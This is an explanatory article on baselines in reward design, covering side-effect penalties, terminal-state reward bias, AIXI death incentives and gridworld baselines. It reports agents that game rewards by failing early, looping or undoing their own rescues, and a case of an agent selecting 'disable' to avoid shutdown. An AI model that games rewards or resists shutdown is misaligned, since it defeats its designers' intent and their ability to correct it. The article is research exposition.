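# Measuring harm against a baseline in reward design

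## What a baseline is and when it changes behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. Its designer writes the scoring rule, called the reward function. A reward function that discourages harm measures it against a baseline, which is an outcome, state or action treated as neutral. For a household robot, the baseline may be the room as the robot found it. For a program that recommends drugs, it may be the patient's likely course under the usual treatment, and for a language model that answers questions, it may be the reply "I don't know". Changing the baseline sometimes has no effect on the learned behaviour, but in other settings it determines whether the program prevents a harm, causes another one or stops acting altogether.

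### A robot, a room and a vase

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) opens with the example of a robot that must get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, with a vase standing in the shortest path. This example is enough to introduce the field's vocabulary.

The robot is the agent. A state is the situation at one moment, here the robot's position and whether the vase is whole. An action is one move, such as a step to the left. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward. Suppose the reward is −1 for every step, which favours shorter paths. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of its rewards. If the path through the vase takes four steps and the path around it takes six, their returns are −4 and −6. Many designers also shrink later rewards with a discount factor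 γ, a number between 0 and 1, by multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away shrinks to about 35 per cent of its original size. The calculations below use no discounting unless stated. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning is a search for the policy with the highest expected return.

With these rewards, the best policy goes straight through the vase, because that route earns −4, the route around it earns −6, and the reward function contains no term for vases. The broken vase is a side effect, a change the agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not require. Victoria Krakovna gave much the same definition on the podcast AXRP and applied the same test, noting that the robot could have walked around the vase. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, so the broken eggs are an intended effect.

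*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) turned side effects, which others had discussed informally, into a research problem for machine learning. It discusses why designers can't just penalise each side effect separately. A designer who foresees that a robot might break a vase can attach a negative reward to breaking it. But the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and in a large environment nobody can list every such disruption. Damaging anything left off the list carries no penalty, so an agent that maximises reward will do so for even a tiny gain on the task.

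Their solution was to penalise change in general. This only makes sense if change tends to be bad, which they expected because the present state of a room or an office may already reflect what people want, so a disruption is more likely to hurt than to help. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, divide the reward into two parts, one for the task and one for how the agent should treat everything else. Designers find the task part fairly easy to write, because the task is what they built the agent for. A penalty on large changes is a rough substitute for the other part.

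Change has to be measured against a baseline. Amodei and colleagues first considered the distance between the present state and the initial one, but an agent penalised for that distance would also resist changes from other sources, including natural processes and other people's actions. They then considered comparing the agent's future with the future under a very passive policy, in which the robot stands still. This isolates the agent's own effects, but standing still is not always passive, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do more damage than one that keeps going. Their third suggestion was to start from a policy that designers know to be safe, if slow, and improve on it. The types of baseline state that researchers later tested in gridworlds are based on the first two ideas.

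### The penalty formula

Most proposals fit one general form. At each time step t the agent receives

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{task}}(s_t, a_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_{t+1}, s'_{t+1})$$

where s is the actual state, a is the action and s′ is the baseline state. The function d is the deviation measure, the formula for how far the actual state lies from the baseline state. The penalty weight λ sets how much a unit of deviation costs in units of task reward. (Krakovna and colleagues write β for it; Lindner and colleagues write λ.) A designer therefore has three things to choose: baseline, deviation measure and penalty weight.

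Let the baseline be the room's initial state, and let d be 1 in every state where the vase is broken and 0 otherwise. If the robot hits the vase on the second of its four steps, it receives a penalty of λ after the second, third and fourth steps, for a return of −4 − 3λ. The return for going around the vase is still −6. The robot therefore goes around the vase when λ exceeds 2/3 and breaks it when λ is below 2/3.

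The omelette example shows what can go wrong when λ is too large. Suppose an omelette gives a net reward of 50 points before the deviation penalty, and the broken eggs add up to 10 units of deviation over the episode. Cooking increases total reward only if λ is below 5. Above 5, the best policy is to leave the eggs unbroken. This is avoidance, which means reducing penalties by not acting, whether by stopping, abstaining, refusing or withdrawing. In these two toy cases, a designer can choose λ from a wide range, between 2/3 and 5. Lindner and colleagues describe environments with no such range, because ordinary movements change a great deal. In those environments, the agent does nothing unless λ is small, and a small λ may make the penalty too weak to prevent real damage.

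Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a strict prohibition. A rule that the agent must never make the starting state unreachable would forbid breaking eggs to make an omelette, however much someone wanted one. A penalty allows the omelette if the task reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs.

The deviation measure also depends on implicit judgements. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a spinning fan can count as a constant feature of the room or a constantly changing one, depending on how the designer represents the state. On AXRP, Krakovna retold an example from Stuart Armstrong in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The spill may not matter if the water is ordinary, but it would if the bucket held some special kind of water, and only information about human preferences can distinguish the two cases. She concluded that an impact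 measure probably cannot be both useful and free of values, which seems right. A penalty formula means the designer has fewer harms to list, but someone still has to decide which differences count.

### Constants that change nothing

The choice of a neutral outcome often doesn't affect behaviour, even though it determines which outcomes score as positive and which as negative. Suppose a designer moves the zero point by adding the same number c to the utility of every outcome. If option A beat option B before, then U(A) > U(B), and so U(A) + c > U(B) + c. The same holds when outcomes are uncertain, because the expected value of U + c is the expected value of U, plus c. The choice between options depends only on the differences in utility between outcomes, which adding c leaves unchanged.

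When rewards arrive step by step, the same result requires all possible trajectories from a state to have the same length. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) states this condition. Adding a constant c to every reward then adds c times that length to every return, which preserves the order of the returns. If the robot's episode always lasts ten steps, with −1 for each step on the way to B and 0 for each step it waits there, the two paths return −4 and −6. Adding 2 to every step's reward changes the returns to 16 and 14, so the robot still goes through the vase. Adding a constant also preserves the order of policies in discounted tasks that never end, because it adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy.

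Learning algorithms use a similar invariance, but there the word "baseline" means something different. A policy-gradient algorithm runs the current policy and makes each action taken more or less likely in proportion to the return that followed. A handful of runs gives a noisy estimate of the right adjustment, so the algorithm reduces the noise by subtracting a baseline b from each return. This baseline is usually a forecast of the return from the state where the action was taken.

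If the vase robot chooses each path half the time and one parameter controls the odds, the score (the rate at which the logarithm of an action's probability rises with the parameter) is +0.5 for the direct path and −0.5 for the detour. Without a baseline, each run's gradient estimate is its return times its score, which gives −4 × 0.5 = −2 for the direct path and −6 × −0.5 = +3 for the detour. The average is +0.5, but neither run is close to it. Subtracting b = −5, the mean return, changes the estimates to 1 × 0.5 and −1 × −0.5. Both equal +0.5, so the average is unchanged and the estimate no longer varies between runs.

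This works because the scores average to zero over the policy's own choices, so b times the score also averages to zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that b must not depend on the sampled action. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, work through the versions common in language-model training, where the model writes a group of G responses to one prompt. One method subtracts the mean reward of the other responses from each response's reward. Another subtracts the mean of the whole group, which strictly breaks the textbook's condition because that mean includes the response's own reward. However, the resulting estimate differs from the first method's only by the factor (G − 1)/G, which can be included in the learning rate.

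Han and Hu also identify a case where the invariance fails. In practice, the program that generates the responses often differs slightly from the one in training. Engineers correct for this by weighting each sample by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities, and they commonly clip or truncate the ratio to limit extreme weights. The weighted scores then generally no longer average to zero, so adding a constant to the reward changes the expected update. Han and Hu recover the invariance by estimating the covariance between the reward and the weighted score instead. The failure is a flaw in estimation and is unrelated to harm. The noise-reducing baseline is a forecast of the return, and it is designed not to change which policy is best.

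### When the zero point matters

A baseline affects choices when losses below it weigh more than gains above it. Let V(s) be 1 if the vase is whole and 0 if it is broken, and let the deviation be the plain difference V(s′) − V(s), which weighs losses and gains equally. The penalty is λV(s′) − λV(s). If the agent cannot influence the baseline state s′, the term λV(s′) is the same whatever the agent does, and in episodes of equal length it adds the same amount to every policy's total penalty. With a plain difference, the designer could therefore choose any such baseline and get the same policy.

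Designers use variants of the plain difference rather than the difference itself. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the truncated difference from the absolute difference. The truncated difference penalizes losses against the baseline and ignores gains, while the absolute difference penalizes changes in either direction. Suppose the vase is unsteady and would have toppled without the robot, so that a baseline of "the robot does nothing" contains a broken vase. The table gives the penalty for one time step.

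| Deviation measure | Baseline whole, vase broken | Baseline whole, vase whole | Baseline broken, vase broken | Baseline broken, vase whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference | λ | 0 | 0 | −λ |
| Truncated difference | λ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute difference | λ | 0 | 0 | λ |

In the first row, a broken vase always incurs a penalty λ higher than a whole one. In the truncated row, moving the baseline removes the penalty for breaking the vase. In the absolute row, the same move reverses the incentive, and the robot receives a penalty for every step on which the vase is whole.

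When outcomes are uncertain, a baseline can change which option is chosen even if a single number describes each outcome. Suppose option A yields 4 for certain, option B yields 0 or 10 with equal chances, and each unit by which an outcome falls short of the baseline carries a penalty of λ = 1. With the baseline at 0, no penalty applies and B wins by 5 to 4. With the baseline at 4, B has an even chance of falling short by 4, which lowers its average by 2, and A wins by 4 to 3. With the baseline at 10, B wins again, by 0 to −2, because no outcome lies above the baseline and the extra weight applies to all of them equally. So the baseline matters here only when it falls between the possible outcomes. Rules that put extra weight on harm to a patient rely on this kind of asymmetry between losses and gains.

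Adding a constant can change behaviour without such an asymmetry when episodes differ in length, because the constant then adds up over different numbers of steps. In the earlier example, the robot receives −1 per step and its episode ends when it reaches B. If 2 is added to every step, as before, the direct path returns +4, the detour returns +6, and circling the room for a hundred steps returns +100. Knox and colleagues use a similar grid to make the point that once the reward per step turns positive, every optimal policy avoids the goal. The robot still receives zero after the episode ends, so each further step now earns more than stopping.

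## Zero reward as the value of stopping

In any task whose episodes can end early, the agent collects zero reward after the end, which makes stopping a baseline whether or not the designer intended it. Positive step rewards give the agent a reason to delay the end, as with the robot circling the room, and negative ones give it a reason to hurry there, even if the episode ends in a fall or a crash. Designers often create these incentives without noticing when they choose the step reward.

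The zero is easy to overlook because it appears nowhere in the reward function. In the usual notation, an episode ends in an absorbing state, an imaginary state that the agent never leaves and where it always earns 0. Many learning programs implement the same assumption. They estimate the value of a state as the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state, and they drop the second term at the end of an episode. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, observes that programmers choose zero because it seems to carry no information, which is true only if the rewards average out to zero.

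### A pit and a goal

Suppose an agent stands one step from a pit worth −1 and four steps from a goal worth +1. Reaching either ends the episode, and every step, including the last, also earns a constant reward c. Without discounting, the pit returns c − 1 and the goal returns 4c + 1. The pit is the better choice when

$$c - 1 > 4c + 1, \quad \text{that is, when } c < -\tfrac{2}{3}.$$

At c = −1, the pit returns −2 and the goal returns −3. The three extra steps to the goal subtract 3 points, but the reward for reaching the goal is only 2 points higher than the reward for reaching the pit.

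A positive c brings in another option, which is to wander for ever. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no time limit, wandering earns c + 0.9c + 0.81c + …, which adds up to 10c. The goal returns c(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) + 0.729, or 3.439c + 0.729, because its +1 arrives on the fourth step. Wandering is better when

$$10c > 3.439c + 0.729, \quad \text{that is, when } c > \tfrac{0.729}{6.561} \approx 0.11.$$

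The distance to the goal makes no difference to this threshold. An agent right beside the goal compares c + 1 with 10c and arrives at the same one-ninth. The table gives the discounted returns for four values of c. (Discounting also moves the threshold for the pit a little, from −0.67 to −0.71.)

| Step reward c | Pit | Goal | Wandering for ever | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2.00 | −2.71 | −10.00 | Pit |
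| −0.1 | −1.10 | 0.39 | −1.00 | Goal |
| 0.05 | −0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Goal |
| 0.2 | −0.80 | 1.42 | 2.00 | Wandering |

Adding a constant c to every step's reward changes behaviour here because the constant isn't added in the absorbing state, where the reward stays 0. Suppose the reward there were w per step instead. The return would then be c − 1 + 9w for the pit, 3.439c + 0.729 + 6.561w for the goal, and still 10c for wandering. The difference between any two of these returns depends on c and w only through w − c, and the agent heads for the goal as long as w − c lies between about −0.11 and 0.71. Raising c and w by the same amount therefore doesn't change the agent's behaviour. The sign of c matters only because w is normally zero.

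Kobayashi tried such a shift on a simulated double pendulum, a jointed pole that the agent must keep upright. The episode ends if the pole falls. The original rewards are positive, with a maximum of 10 per step, and subtracting 10 from each made them negative. With the end of the episode valued at zero, one learning algorithm's mean score fell from about 8,660 to 35.5, and another's fell from about 5,500 to 35.6. These low scores barely varied across each algorithm's twelve training runs, so every run had settled on the same early failure.

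He saw the same thing on a physical robot, a chain of five motorised joints hanging from a bar. The robot was supposed to learn to swing. An episode counted as a failure and stopped when any motor drew more than 1 ampere. The reward was negative at every step and did not depend on current. With zero as the value of stopping, the robot learned to fail as fast as possible, because failing avoided further negative rewards.

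### Survival bias and termination bias

The effect is harder to spot when a program learns the reward. In imitation learning, the program works from recordings of an expert. A widely used method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a classifier called the discriminator alongside the agent. For each state and action, the discriminator outputs D, its estimate of the probability that the expert produced them. The agent's reward increases with D.

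Two formulas for that reward are common: −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Both rise as D rises, but they affect an agent differently when its episodes can end. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) describes how always-positive rewards produce survival bias, in which the agent delays finishing the task to keep collecting reward, while always-negative rewards produce termination bias, in which it ends the episode as quickly as it can.

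Their arithmetic for survival bias assumes a perfect discriminator that pays R for each action the expert would have taken and 0 for any other. An agent one step from finishing can take the expert's last action, earn R and stop. Or it can alternate for ever between a wrong action and a right one, which earns

$$0 + \gamma R + 0 + \gamma^3 R + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}R.$$

The loop earns at least as much reward as finishing once γ reaches about 0.618. Designers usually set γ close to 1, and at 0.99 the loop earns nearly 50R. A better discriminator would not help, because this one already makes no mistakes.

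Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, had identified the problem two years earlier, and one of their experiments shows how much of an agent's apparent skill can come from the reward's sign alone. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot task whose episodes end if the robot falls into a bad pose, they replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that output 0.5 for everything. Under −log(1 − D), this gives the same positive reward at every step. The agent saw no demonstrations, yet it reached about a third of the expert's score and beat an agent that had learned by copying the expert's actions directly. Success in Hopper depends mostly on staying upright, so survival bias happened to help. Published results on such tasks may therefore be weaker evidence about the learned reward than they appear.

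*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a pair of test environments that isolate the effect. Each has three states. The agent can move back and forth between the first two until a limit of ten steps, or move from the second to the third, which ends the episode. In EarlyTerm+, every state gives a reward of +1, so the best policy is to keep moving between the first two states. In EarlyTerm−, every state gives −1, so the best policy is to end the episode as soon as possible. An algorithm that has learned the reward should pass both tests, while one that is biased toward long or short episodes will pass one and fail the other.

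Of the three GAIL implementations they tested, two matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random behaviour in EarlyTerm−, and the third did the reverse. So implementations of the same published algorithm can have opposite biases, and switching between them may change a researcher's results even though the method is the same.

Freire and colleagues also tested a program that learns from a judge's picks of the better of two short segments of behaviour. Its results varied from expert level to random between training runs. The segments were all the same length, so in EarlyTerm they all had the same total reward, and comparing them could not show whether a step was worth more or less than stopping. The program therefore kept whatever reward its random starting values had given it.

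Learning from comparisons can't determine where zero reward lies, because adding a constant to every return leaves all the preferences unchanged. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) address this by hand, forcing all estimated returns in a task to have the same sign, which they choose to suit the task. For landing a simulated aircraft they chose negative rewards, since episodes generally end in success and they did not want the agent to linger. Their two other flying tasks have a fixed length, and they call the choice of positive rewards there arbitrary. This practice is sensible, but the designer must know in advance whether ending an episode is good.

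### Giving the end a reward of its own

Kostrikov and colleagues proposed learning that from the expert too. They add the absorbing state to the recordings and let the discriminator judge it like any other state. If the expert's episodes end and the agent's do not, being finished looks expert-like and earns a high reward; if the expert keeps going, it earns a low one. The return from the last step becomes

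$$R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + \frac{\gamma\, r(s_{\text{abs}})}{1-\gamma},$$

where the second term is the learned reward of the absorbing state, collected for ever. In the pit-and-goal example this amounts to learning w instead of fixing it at zero.

The repair, learning a reward for the absorbing state, was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block in as few frames as possible or push one block next to another. The agent had 600 demonstrations that people had recorded in virtual reality. With the reward −log(1 − D) and no reward for the absorbing state, it failed completely, but with a learned reward for that state it soon imitated the demonstrators.

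The weakness is that every ending leads to the same absorbing state. The implementation represents this state with a marker set to 1 and zeros for everything else, so the discriminator can't tell from it how the episode ended. This does no damage when success is the only way to finish. In the pit-and-goal example, however, an expert who always reaches the goal leads the discriminator to reward the absorbing state, and the agent can get the same reward three steps sooner by entering the pit. The agent should choose the pit once w exceeds c by more than about 0.71.

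Jena and colleagues looked for this in five small gridworlds. In the first two, an empty room and a room with a key and a locked door, an episode can end early only at the goal. In the other three, it can also end early in failure. One has four doors, and opening any of them ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. Another requires the agent to open a red door before a blue one, and the episode ends when the blue door opens, even if the red one is still closed. In the last, the episode ends if the agent enters lava. The table gives the percentage of test episodes in which the agent succeeded.

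| Reward | Empty room | Key and door | Four doors | Red then blue | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), always positive | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| log D, always negative | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| log 0.5, the same negative reward every step | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Learned reward for the absorbing state | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| log D − log(1 − D), either sign | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

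The first agent failed in every room because of survival bias. The agent in the third row learned nothing from the expert but still solved the empty room every time, because leaving was the only way to stop losing points. When there were four doors, it went to the nearest one. The learned terminal reward did worse than plain log D in all three rooms with bad endings, which is consistent with the explanation that it can't tell the endings apart. The size of the gap is less reliable, because each figure comes from three training runs with twenty test episodes each, and Jena and colleagues wrote their own version of the method using a different learning algorithm from the original.

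Jena and colleagues prefer the formula in the last row, which they call neutral because it can take either sign. Under a perfect discriminator, a wrong action now earns −R instead of 0, so an agent that loops loses R before it gains γR, and ending the episode early with a wrong action also earns −R. But Kostrikov and colleagues had already examined this formula and found a problem at the start of training. The discriminator can then easily distinguish the agent from the expert, so D is low, nearly every step earns a negative reward, and agents commonly learn to end the episode early. The proof by Jena and colleagues doesn't cover that phase because it assumes an agent that can already collect R by acting like the expert. The agents in their gridworlds evidently got through it, but agents might not on a harder task.

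Kobayashi's repair deliberately sets the value of ending an episode too low, by an amount that shrinks as the agent's situation becomes steady. This removes the incentive to fail on purpose, and of the three methods he tried on the swinging robot, it was the only one with which the robot learned to swing. The drawback is that success also ends the episode, so it gets the low value too. On a simulated reaching task with negative rewards, one algorithm scored −11.4 with the low value and −8.6 with zero. Kobayashi considers needless searching after a success a smaller fault than learning to fail, which seems right for a robot that can break itself.

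### Missing probability as death

The same zero appears in the theory of AIXI, which has no terminal states. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. It considers every environment a computer program could generate, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but theorists use it to study how very capable agents might behave. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns a percept consisting of an observation and a reward.

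Some programs get stuck and never produce the next percept, and no general procedure can filter them out. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to the possible next percepts may therefore add up to less than 1, which makes them a semimeasure. If one percept has probability 0.5 and the only other has 0.3, 0.2 is missing. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing part as the probability that the agent dies. An agent in this theory is a rule that turns a history of percepts into an action, so if no percept arrives, the agent takes no further action.

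Their Theorem 5 compares this environment with a second one in which the missing 0.2 probability goes to a death state that the agent never leaves and where the reward is always 0. Every policy has the same value in both environments, because value is a sum of rewards multiplied by their probabilities and the death state adds only zeros. When probability is missing, the agent therefore behaves as if death had a reward of exactly 0, although no one specified that number.

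This is also why shifting the rewards matters. If both percepts in the example have a reward of 0.5, the expected reward for the step is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Subtracting 1 from each reward makes it 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4. If the probabilities added up to 1, the shift would lower the expected reward by 1 for every action. Here it lowers it by only 0.8, because the missing 0.2 of probability still contributes zero. The riskier an action is, the less the shift lowers its value.

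Martin and colleagues first apply this to an agent that already knows its true environment, which they call AIμ. An action that leads to certain death has value 0. Theorem 7 takes rewards that are never negative, as in the standard range from 0 to 1, and assumes that at least one available action has a value other than 0. That value must then be positive, so AIμ never chooses certain death. Theorem 8 takes rewards that are always negative. Every action that keeps the agent alive now has a value below 0, so AIμ chooses certain death whenever it can. Moving the range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] thus turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best. (At the edge of that second range, a life of nothing but zero rewards would tie with death.)

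The effect fades for AIXI itself, because it has to learn its environment. Each time it survives a risk, it gains evidence that the environment is safe rather than dangerous, and it can't learn from its own death, the one event that would be evidence of danger. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimate of the chance of dying on the path it follows tends to zero, even if the true chance does not. It may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

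They suggest that negative rewards might serve as a tripwire, since the agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, before it could improve itself further. They add that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous and that giving it a safe way to end itself would be a hard design problem. The proposal also assumes that the agent has no other way to raise its reward to zero, which seems a strong assumption about a system competent enough to be a concern.

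### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether missing probability should be interpreted as death. A program that stops producing percepts may just be a hypothesis that has run out of predictions, in which case the missing 0.2 means that the agent has no idea what comes next. They represent this ignorance with a credal set, which contains every probability distribution that results from dividing the missing 0.2 among the possible futures. They value a policy by its lowest expected return over the set, which they compute with the Choquet integral.

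This makes no difference for the standard agent. Their Theorem 11 shows that when rewards are never negative and can be 0, the two readings give every policy the same value, because the worst possible future gives a reward of 0 at every step, as death does.

The readings give different results when 0 is not a possible reward. In one of their examples, action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. A reward at step t is multiplied by 1/2ᵗ. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If ending means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. If ending means ignorance, the worst future gives 1 per step, since the environment has no lower reward. That adds another 2/3, which raises the value of always taking action 2 to 4/3, so the agent chooses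 action 2.

Negative rewards produce the opposite change. With rewards between −1 and 0, the worst future gives a reward of −1 forever, so an action after which the agent can predict nothing gets the lowest possible value. Under the death reading it got the highest, so the incentive to seek death disappears. Adding a constant to all the rewards also no longer changes the agent's preferences, because every distribution in the credal set sums to 1. In effect, the baseline is now the bottom of the reward range instead of zero, and it shifts with that range.

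Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory. They know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, but they concede that ignorance alone gives no reason to assume the worst. As an alternative, they mention finding a principled way to rescale the remaining probabilities so that none is missing.

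## Three gridworlds: starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction as baselines

The designer of a side-effect penalty chooses its baseline deliberately, whereas nobody chose the baseline that sent the agent into the pit in the pit-and-goal example. A poor choice can still lead the agent to cause harm that it would not have caused without the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues traced particular harms to particular baselines in an experiment they published in 2018 and revised heavily in 2019. Both versions use gridworlds, small simulated worlds where the agent moves from square to square. Earlier methods had each tied one baseline to one deviation measure, so when an agent misbehaved it was hard to tell which was the cause. Krakovna and colleagues varied the two separately.

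### The baseline states

Suppose a robot has spent ten minutes tidying a kitchen. It has washed a cup and, with its latest action, put away a plate. Meanwhile, a kettle that someone else switched on has boiled.

The starting-state baseline is the kitchen as it was ten minutes ago, so the boiled kettle, the clean cup and the stored plate all count as deviations. The inaction baseline is the kitchen as it would be now if the robot had stood still throughout. The kettle would have boiled anyway, so only the cup and the plate count. The stepwise inaction baseline is the kitchen as it would be if the robot had stood still instead of putting away the plate. The cup would still be clean, so only the plate counts.

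The 2018 experiment compared the starting state with inaction. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues added a variant of it to their revision. Turner and colleagues also pointed out that each baseline rests on an assumption about what keeps the world in good order: for the starting state, that someone had already arranged things well, and for inaction, that things would have turned out well if left alone. The stepwise baseline allows for people and natural processes that keep adjusting to what the agent has done, so it starts from the present situation, including the agent's past effects.

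The inaction baseline came from *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017), where inaction meant a world in which nobody managed to switch the AI on. Armstrong and Levinstein were thinking of a system much more powerful than a gridworld agent. An AI told to filter spam could succeed by shutting down the internet, and they wanted a penalty that would rule this out without a list of forbidden acts. Their formula has the general form given earlier, but they put an upper bound on the task utility and none on the penalty, so that the AI cannot justify an enormous impact by an enormous success.

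To make the never-switched-on world something the AI can reason about, they suggested sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI can then compare two forecasts of the future, one given that the signal arrived and one given that it didn't. Millions or billions of varied measurements describe each possible world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is the largest change in probability that the AI's presence makes to any combination v of these values:

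$$d = \max_v \left| P(v \mid \text{on}) - P(v \mid \text{off}) \right|$$

Outside a gridworld, almost everything an agent does changes the future somehow, which is a problem for any inaction baseline. Comparing probabilities deals with this problem. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because the breakfast included apricots, and Alice wins a very close election. The effect is large, but if the AI had no way of predicting it, the forecasts of the election with and without the breakfast were nearly the same, so the penalty is close to zero.

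Armstrong and Levinstein noted that if the AI failed to start, its designers would probably become suspicious and try again, and that the AI would have to leave those attempts out of its calculation. The gridworld version avoids this difficulty because the simulator replaces every action since the start with a no-op.

Researchers on side effects use the baseline to measure impact, which does not imply that an inactive agent is a good one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes this use from that of other researchers, who use an inactive agent's score as a benchmark for performance.

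### A dish of sushi and a vase

In the Sushi gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after every action, and a customer eats the sushi when it reaches the end. The agent can take the dish off the belt by stepping into its square. The sushi has nothing to do with the agent's task, so the agent should leave it alone.

Under the starting-state baseline, the agent takes the sushi off the belt to keep the customer from eating it. Once the sushi is eaten, the world can never return to its starting state, and the agent is penalised for this on every remaining step. This behaviour is called interference. The agent prevents a change that someone else would have made, because the penalty counts that change as a deviation. In the 2018 version, Krakovna and colleagues tried three deviation measures with the starting-state baseline, and all of them produced interference.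 Under the inaction baseline, the sushi gets eaten with or without the agent, so the agent has no reason to prevent it, and the agents left the sushi alone apart from occasional accidents.

A penalty can encourage interference even if its formula doesn't include a starting state. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues proposed rewarding an agent for remaining able to do tasks it might receive later. But other people's irreversible actions can also make future tasks impossible, which gives the agent a reason to stop those people. The proposal therefore also needed a comparison with a baseline.

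In the Vase gridworld, the object on the belt is a vase that breaks when it falls off the end. The agent's task is to rescue it, for a reward of 50. In the 2018 version, this reward is the only difference from Sushi. The starting-state baseline works well because the vase was whole at the start. The inaction baseline works poorly because the vase would have broken without the agent, so a broken vase counts as no harm.

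With the inaction baseline, no positive penalty makes it optimal to rescue the vase and keep it safe, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps and the vase would break after five if the agent did nothing. The agent loses λ for every later step on which the vase is still whole. An agent that rescues the vase and leaves it on the floor is penalized for 15 steps and ends with 50 − 15λ. An agent that rescues the vase and promptly puts it back, so that it breaks two steps late, ends with 50 − 2λ, which is higher for every positive λ. If λ is above 25, even this return is negative, and the best policy is to let the vase fall without rescuing it.

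The 2018 agents behaved the same way when the penalty was the distance between the actual and baseline positions of the agent and the object. At high λ the agent never touched the vase. At low λ it took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back. Krakovna and colleagues called this "overcompensation", and it is now usually called "offsetting". Some offsetting is useful, such as closing a door after going through it, but here it destroys the vase the agent was supposed to save. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of this research, add that the harm from offsetting may grow with time, because people make decisions that depend on a change and then suffer when an agent reverses it.

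Choosing between these two baselines can't avoid both interference and offsetting. In both gridworlds, the belt carries an object to an irreversible outcome. A person wants that outcome in Sushi, but in Vase the designer has asked the agent to prevent it. A baseline that ignores the task will therefore be wrong in one of the gridworlds unless the deviation measure compensates.

### Paying for each action once

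The stepwise baseline removes the reason to put the vase back. Suppose the agent receives a penalty of λ whenever an action leaves the vase somewhere other than where a no-op would have left it. The rescue incurs this penalty because a no-op would have left the vase on the belt. At the next step, the vase is on the floor in both the actual world and the baseline, so standing still incurs no penalty, even though the effect of the rescue lasts for the rest of the episode. Putting the vase back would incur a second penalty of λ. An agent that keeps the vase safe ends with 50 − λ, compared with 50 − 2λ for one that puts it back.

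With the same baseline, the agent also leaves the sushi alone. The belt keeps moving during a no-op, so the agent incurs no penalty when the customer eats the sushi and would incur one for taking it away.

However, a comparison over one step misses damage that happens later. Suppose a robot finds a vase in its way and sets it on a moving belt. At that step the vase is one square from where it would have been, and the robot is penalized for moving it one square. The robot then stands still. Each no-op is compared with a no-op, so the penalty is zero at every later step, including the one when the vase hits the floor, and the robot is never penalized for breaking it.

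Turner and colleagues work through a case where the gap is much larger. An agent will be shut down unless it selects an action called "disable" within the first two steps. Suppose it is penalized for changes in how long it could stay switched on, counting 1 for each step, discounted by γ. If it selects "disable" immediately, this value is 1/(1 − γ). If it waits one step, it can still select "disable" at the next, so the value is γ/(1 − γ). The penalty is the difference between the two, which is 1. If disabling were instead compared with doing nothing throughout, which leads to shutdown, the penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor they used, 0.996. The one-step penalty is so small because it is calculated as if the agent, after doing nothing once, would immediately act in its own interest.

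Inaction rollouts correct this by extending both sides of the comparison. Let T(s, a) be the state that follows action a in state s, and let T∅ stand for one step of doing nothing. In the notation of Naiff and Goel, the simulator compares

$$T_\varnothing^{\,\tau-1}\big(T(s_t, a_t)\big) \quad \text{with} \quad T_\varnothing^{\,\tau}(s_t).$$

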